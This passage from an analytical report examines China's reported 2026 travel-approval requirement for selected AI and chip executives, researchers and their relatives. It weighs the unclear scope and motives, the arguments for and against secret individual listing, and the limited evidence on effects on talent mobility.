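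Enforcing the requirement on spouses would also be harder. A company that holds an executive's passport has no obvious way to collect her husband's, since he works for somebody else. This is speculation, but officials could give his name to the border authorities, or rely on her to keep him from travelling because she doesn't want trouble with the agency that approves her own trips.

### Needing approval because of someone else's work

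In May, Bloomberg's sources said officials chose people who were critically important to the country. The furniture salesman does not meet that standard himself, so if he needs approval, it is because he is married to someone who does.

A person can come under the requirement through their own importance or through a family tie. We don't know whether officials list relatives by name or treat them as attached to the executive's entry. If an executive divorced, a spouse covered only through that entry should no longer need approval, but a spouse listed separately might stay on the list until somebody removed them. The same question would arise if officials decided that the executive no longer mattered.

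The stated reason for the restrictions has also changed slightly. The May report described people who were strategically important and did advanced AI work. According to the September summaries, the executives whose relatives are restricted do work that officials consider critical to national security. Officials may be using a stricter test before restricting an executive's relatives, which would explain why only some executives' relatives need approval. It could equally be the same test in different words, since Bloomberg saw no written criteria either time.

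The official motive is unconfirmed. 吳 writes that officials want to keep key staff and their close relatives from becoming a channel for technology leaks abroad, but names no official and cites no document. 吳 also reports outsiders' speculation that the authorities would cite the family's personal safety but really want to stop whole families from fleeing.

The second motive fits the measure better. A piano teacher married to an AI executive probably knows no technical secrets to leak. But an executive whose spouse and children stay in China while they travel has a strong reason to come back, so officials worried about executives leaving for good would have a reason to control the family's travel too.

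### Did relatives in the state sector already need approval?

According to two of the summaries, some earlier travel restrictions also covered relatives. 도현정 writes that China already restricted travel by people who handle key technologies and by their families. 吳 writes that limits on people in sensitive posts, such as nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, sometimes extended to relatives. Both were retelling Bloomberg, so they may have taken this from the same sentence. Neither names a specific rule, employer or family.

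The two sets of institutional rules described earlier aren't evidence of a general practice of covering employees' relatives. Zhejiang Normal University registers its employees but not their spouses. The mapping academy's 2019 rules allow staff an extra private trip when a spouse or child has an official posting abroad, so those relatives evidently could leave China. Stricter institutions may have different rules, and a nuclear weapons laboratory probably wouldn't publish its own.

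Chinese authorities have stopped relatives from leaving China in other circumstances, including the families of human rights lawyers mentioned in Song's study. They did this to pressure people they regarded as opponents, whereas an AI executive's husband would need approval because the state values his wife's work. The claim about relatives of people in sensitive state posts is plausible, but the available accounts don't establish it.

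吳 also treats Order No. 841, which took effect two weeks before Bloomberg's report, as a legal basis for the wider restrictions. This is doubtful because the order's technology ban requires a violation and, as SecurityLab notes, the published text has no general category for the families of AI specialists.

### Chip executives

The reported coverage includes chip executives, so it extends beyond companies that build AI models. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train these models, and the United States restricts exports of those chips to China. Chinese chip companies are trying to make substitutes, so the head of one could easily matter as much to China's AI plans as the founder of a model developer.

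Bloomberg's claim was about the relatives of chip executives, but the executives almost certainly need approval themselves. 黃 describes these relatives as family members of people already under restriction, and it would be strange to restrict the relatives' travel but not the executives'.

The summaries don't specify which part of the chip industry they mean. Designing AI processors is closely related to the "advanced AI work" in the May report, so officials could have put the chief executive of a company that does this on the lists from the start. Making simple chips for washing machines is much less related. The summaries also give no clear evidence about chip engineers below executive level. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화* (정승필, 2026), from the South Korean site iNews24, reports more broadly that agencies told some "key personnel" in AI and chips that their families' foreign trips need approval.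 But the article doesn't mention engineers, and the people it goes on to describe are founders, heads of companies and executives.

An executive at a well-known AI chip company in mainland China told the Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao Daily that the company's staff with access to secrets, himself included, had for several years faced limits on leaving the country. Even a trip to Hong Kong needed strict approval. His wife and children could still travel as before, and the children could apply to study abroad as usual, according to *中國收緊AI人才出境管控* (2026).

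His case suggests that part of the apparent growth since May may have happened earlier. At least one chip company's staff needed approval years before Bloomberg wrote about AI professionals, so some of the chip executives in the September report may already have needed it too, and only the restrictions on their relatives may be new. But Sing Tao uses the State Secrets Law's term for people with access to secrets, and that law has long required such people to get approval. The executive may therefore have needed approval under that law without being on the lists.

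His family's freedom to travel is consistent with Bloomberg's report, which said only that some executives' relatives need approval. But it contradicts the headline of his own interview, which says the families of staff with access to secrets must get approval. Sing Tao named neither the man nor his company, so his account is no easier to check than those of Bloomberg's sources. Still, he was describing his own situation to a different newsroom, which is rare in coverage of this requirement.

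It is unclear from Bloomberg's reports whether trips to Hong Kong count as overseas travel. The executive said his trips there needed approval, but the rules for people with access to secrets may be stricter than those for AI staff.

### The plan to add more people

Bloomberg's sources said the authorities intended to add people to the list over time. This is weaker evidence than the claim that officials have already contacted several people about their relatives, because plans can change. It is also unclear from the summaries how the sources knew of the plan.

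The summaries also don't specify whether officials would next add more founders and researchers like those already chosen, more relatives, or people in another industry. The 2025 advice against visiting the United States covered robotics companies as well as AI companies, but no published report says that robotics staff need approval under the 2026 requirement.

Without a total for May or September, nobody outside the government can measure the growth. The lists may have gained a few dozen names or several thousand over the summer.

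No firms appear in the summaries beyond the two that Bloomberg named in May. InternetUA relays a 23 September Gizmodo report that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating Moonshot AI and DeepSeek on suspicion of passing users' requests to Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Officials worried that this might have exposed confidential data to a foreign model, and the regulator had summoned the heads of several leading Chinese AI labs. The investigation could give the authorities another reason to watch the labs' managers closely, but it isn't evidence that anyone at Moonshot needs approval to travel.

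### What happened after September?

The latest known report on coverage is 吳's 1 October summary of Bloomberg's story. No later report of another group, a newly named firm or a refused trip has been found. The two months without news don't show that coverage stayed the same, because the Chinese-language press may have published such a report, and a company would have little reason to announce that its staff had just joined the lists.

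SecurityLab noted on 30 September that the industry ministry had not commented publicly on the extension, and that nobody had published the job positions, companies or criteria that determine whose relatives need approval.

There is no sign that the requirement has eased either. 黃's summary says Meta had begun to separate its operations and data systems from those of Manus by late September, but not whether the startup's two founders could leave China again. Chinese and American officials formally discussed AI for the first time at trade talks in New York on 20 September and agreed to meet again by the end of November. Sing Tao reported the talks in the same article as its interview and doesn't mention travel by AI staff among the subjects.

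As of 5 December 2026, Bloomberg's 28 September report still describes the broadest covered group of any sourced report. That group consists of selected founders, researchers and executives, including some in the chip industry, and the spouses and children of some of the executives. It is unknown whether officials have since carried out their plan to add more people.

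## What are the arguments for and against choosing people this way?

Officials reportedly select individuals instead of whole job categories, and keep both the names and the criterion secret. They could still select individuals while publishing what makes someone strategically important and telling each listed person privately. The case for selecting individuals is fairly good, but the case for keeping the criterion secret is much weaker.

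I found no public defence of the lists by a Chinese official or scholar, although the Chinese-language press may contain one. I have therefore reconstructed much of the case in favour from what people have said about related subjects.

### The case for choosing individuals

A defender would probably start by arguing that people carry valuable know-how in their heads. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, said this of Chinese scholars who leave the United States for China. "What moves with the researcher is tacit knowledge," Lee said in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, giving the ability to spot useful research questions as an example. The same is true of people who leave China. An engineer who has spent two years learning which training methods fail can take that knowledge to California without taking any documents,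 and her job title is a poor guide to how much of it she has.

Beijing can also act more easily before people leave. Kam (2026) wrote in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* that Beijing's demand to reverse the Manus sale shows how hard it is to regulate Chinese talent and technology once they are offshore. A defender of the lists could add that asking a founder to get approval for a trip is much easier than unwinding a $2 billion takeover.

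Travel controls can't stop every leak, since the engineer could explain a method to a foreign colleague on a video call. But tacit knowledge is hard to pass on that way, so keeping her in China would still protect some of it. Alexander Yen, a doctoral candidate in international relations at Oxford, opposes such controls but accepts in an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs that they may help China "lock in key AI personnel".

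Some Chinese scholars share the underlying concern about talent. Di argues in *China's AI Strategy* that supremacy in AI will depend partly on how well a country can attract and retain talented people. A country can also retain people by paying them well, so this argument isn't a defence of travel controls.

The other main argument, which is entirely a reconstruction, is that individual selection affects fewer people. Officials who assess AI staff one by one could exempt nearly all of them. A rule for the whole profession would make a junior programmer ask permission for a week in Thailand, even if she knows nothing a foreign company would want. Zhejiang Normal University's rules have this problem because they require every associate professor to be registered, regardless of subject.

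That argument depends on the lists staying short. Their length is unknown, and according to 黃, officials already restrict some relatives and plan to add more people. If the lists grow to include most of the good engineers at the leading companies, they will burden nearly as many people as a rule for the whole profession would, and the people listed still won't have a written rule to consult.

### Does secrecy protect anything?

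A defender could say that a published list would help foreign recruiters and intelligence services identify the people on it. This argument is also a reconstruction, and it's only partly convincing because many of the names are already public. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025) analysed the 223 authors named on DeepSeek's five foundational papers, including their citations and the institutions they had worked for, and a recruiter could quickly do the same.

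A recruiter could still learn from the lists whom the Chinese government most fears losing, possibly including engineers who never publish. So there is a reasonable case for keeping the names secret.

The criterion doesn't have to be secret as well. Stating that the requirement covers people who lead the training of a company's largest models would identify only people who were already easy to find. The best reason for hiding the criterion is that people could plan around it. An engineer who knew that leading a training project would put her on the lists might turn the job down, or leave China before starting it. Officials may also not want to reveal which technologies they consider most valuable.

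### Would people who aren't listed stop travelling?

Suppose the researcher in Hangzhou has heard nothing from any agency and wants to go to the conference in Seoul. She can't look up whether she needs approval. She might cancel because she fears being turned back at the airport or doesn't want to draw attention to herself by asking. If many people did this, the requirement would restrict far more travel than the lists alone would.

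There is no published evidence that this has happened in China, but Chinese researchers in the United States have behaved somewhat similarly. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that many of them said they were wary of leaving the country in case American officials didn't let them back in. The comparison is imperfect because they risked losing a career in America, whereas the Hangzhou researcher might lose only a plane ticket. Still, their caution shows that uncertainty about crossing a border can keep people from traveling.

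The best reply is that agencies contact the people they list, so anyone who has heard nothing can travel. That holds only if agencies contact everyone they list, and nobody knows whether they do. Officials could announce that only people they have notified need approval, which would reassure the Hangzhou researcher without revealing any names or any part of the criterion.

Less prominent people may be affected more than the elite. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an excerpt from an article by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, cites Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies. It suggests that students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs may become less mobile, while elite researchers, founders and executives may still have the networks and resources to move between countries. The article attributes this to visa restrictions, export controls and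 security reviews as well as travel scrutiny, so the prediction isn't specifically about the lists. If the prediction is right, much of the harm will fall on people whom officials never meant to restrict.

### Would ambitious engineers leave sooner?

Selecting people by importance creates an odd incentive, because the better an engineer becomes, the more likely she is to need permission to travel. *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*, from the German technology news site heise, says some people might go abroad earlier to keep international careers open. Tom's Hardware makes the same prediction about engineers who aren't yet on a list, but neither article offers data.

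One reply is that leaving China has become harder and staying more attractive. A 24-year-old who wants to work in San Francisco needs an American visa, and she can find plenty of well-paid AI jobs in Beijing or Hangzhou. She may also decide, usually correctly, that she is unlikely ever to be important enough to be listed.

A defender could add that an engineer who leaves at 24 takes fewer secrets than one who leaves at 34. This is a good reply if officials mainly want to prevent leaks, but a poor one if they want to keep talented people, because China would lose the work the younger engineer might have done over the next ten years.

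According to Farquharson's summary in *Sinicising AI*, the prominent Chinese scholar Zheng Yongnian argued in 2025 that China should ease regulation of its AI entrepreneurs or see talent and innovation go abroad, as happened with Manus. Zheng was writing about regulation in general, before anyone had reported the approval requirement.

### Would companies find it harder to hire?

Bloomberg commented that the restrictions could undercut Chinese companies' efforts to keep prized engineers, and Semafor repeated this. Fortune made a similar prediction and quoted Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for retaining talent. Ma said this earlier in May, before Bloomberg's story, so he wasn't commenting on the requirement.

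The objection is weaker than it looks for competition between Chinese companies. If an engineer stays listed when she moves from Alibaba to ByteDance, the listing gives her no reason to prefer either company. The requirement may even help both companies compete with foreign employers, who would find it harder to interview her in person. Companies with customers abroad would suffer more because they need their best engineers to travel. A well-known company would also suffer more if people believed that joining it made them more likely to be listed.

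Founders can also choose where to start a company. In a column on the Manus case, *China’s Unwinding of the Manus Deal Highlights a Key US Advantage* (QOSHE, 2026), Charles Mok asks who would start a company somewhere "you can get rich but you can never leave". That describes an exit ban better than an approval requirement, under which at least some people can apparently still travel. But the difference might not reassure a founder choosing between Shanghai and Singapore.

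*China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) reports broader criticisms from two other experts, citing the German broadcaster DW. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the investment bank Natixis, expects restrictions on skilled workers to do more damage than tighter controls on money. "You cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane," she said. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, warned that the controls could reduce confidence and speed up capital flight. Both were discussing the September border regulation and wider economic controls, so their comments apply only indirectly to the lists.

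Pay is unlikely to show whether companies are compensating AI staff for lost freedom to travel. ByteDance has offered its AI team special stock options, and a Chinese robotics startup advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist, according to Semafor. But companies would also pay more if they were competing for the same few people, as American companies do.

### Would researchers abroad still come home?

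Yen warns that returning to China "can mean losing the freedom to leave", and Tom's Hardware also says the requirement might discourage people from going back. This may be the most serious drawback, because China has gained a great deal from a small number of returnees.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. The ten included two startup founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, did a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went home to start Moonshot AI.

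A researcher like Yang would have good reason to expect to be listed. If the requirement had deterred just two of those ten people from returning, the number would have looked trivial, but China might have lost Moonshot. The group is too small to use for predicting how many people will return now, and the study can't show the requirement's effect because it ended before Bloomberg's report.

But other reasons for returning may matter more. In *Reverse Brain Drain*, Chen considers American funding cuts, visa rules and Chinese recruitment packages as reasons top scientists move to China. An article reposted by Fudan University in Shanghai describes a renowned professor who went back partly because Western countries were refusing visas to his Chinese doctoral candidates. Returning made it easier for him to work with his students, whatever the effect on his own travel.

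Scientists haven't stopped moving to China. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel laureate and the creator of a plant-identification app among those who had moved by 10 July. The list is a selection of interesting cases rather than a representative sample. It also extends beyond AI, and some of the people on it must have decided to move well before late May.

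China is also trying to recruit foreigners. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). There is no published answer on whether foreign recruits could leave China freely after becoming important to a Chinese lab, which probably makes recruiting them harder.

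### Can anyone challenge an unpublished criterion?

A founder who hasn't seen the criteria can't show that she doesn't meet them. Officials could list her because they overestimate her technical role, because a rival exaggerated it, or because someone dislikes her politics, and outsiders couldn't tell which. Keeping the criteria secret also makes it hard for honest officials to notice when colleagues in another city apply a different standard.

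A defender could reply that AI changes too quickly for a fixed definition, and that publishing one wouldn't protect the founder much anyway, since Chinese law already contains terms as vague as "national security or interests". The first point has some force, because a technical threshold written in 2024 would probably be useless by now. But officials can update a published criterion, and even a vague one would help her decide whether to argue about her access to secrets or her value to the industry. This objection is the hardest to answer, because officials could also give her their reasons privately and still protect nearly everything that secrecy might protect.

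### Is there any evidence of these effects?

The best recent data come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published on 23 September 2026. They used AI tools to trace the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025. They call researchers "Chinese-origin" if they took an undergraduate degree in China.

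| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all sampled researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share of all sampled researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

More Chinese researchers were already staying in China before the reported requirement existed. Ma and Yang think the likely causes are the growth of China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules. The 2022 study's much smaller sample may also account for some of the change.

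The last row of the table compares Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with US-origin researchers in China, but news reports have misread it. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, one made "the reverse move". The ratio leaves out Chinese researchers who returned, such as Yang Zhilin, who studied in Beijing and took a doctorate in Pittsburgh, so it can't show whether Chinese researchers have become more or less willing to return.

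A future edition of the study could not easily isolate the requirement's effect. The share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China rose by 12 percentage points in three years, or about four a year, so a similar rise in 2026 would only continue the trend. The listed group may also be too small to change the share noticeably. If the sample is representative, NeurIPS 2025 had roughly 14,600 Chinese-origin authors. Even if 200 of them were on the lists and all 200 stayed in China only because of the requirement, the share would rise by less than 1.5 percentage points.

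Any effect could also take years to appear. IANS notes that many researchers in the data chose where to work several years ago, so recent American visa restrictions may not show up yet. Likewise, if a student in Boston is deciding now whether to go home in 2029, that choice would not show up until then.

Conference papers are an even worse guide to short trips. If officials refused to let a listed researcher go to Seoul, her name would still be on the paper and a colleague could present it.

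Isolating the effect would require comparing listed researchers with similar unlisted ones before and after May 2026. Only the authorities know who is in which group. Outsiders could compare Alibaba and DeepSeek with other Chinese labs, but most employees at those two firms may be unlisted, and the other labs may also have listed staff. A confidential survey asking unlisted researchers whether they had cancelled trips would be more useful, though people who were afraid to travel might also be afraid to answer.
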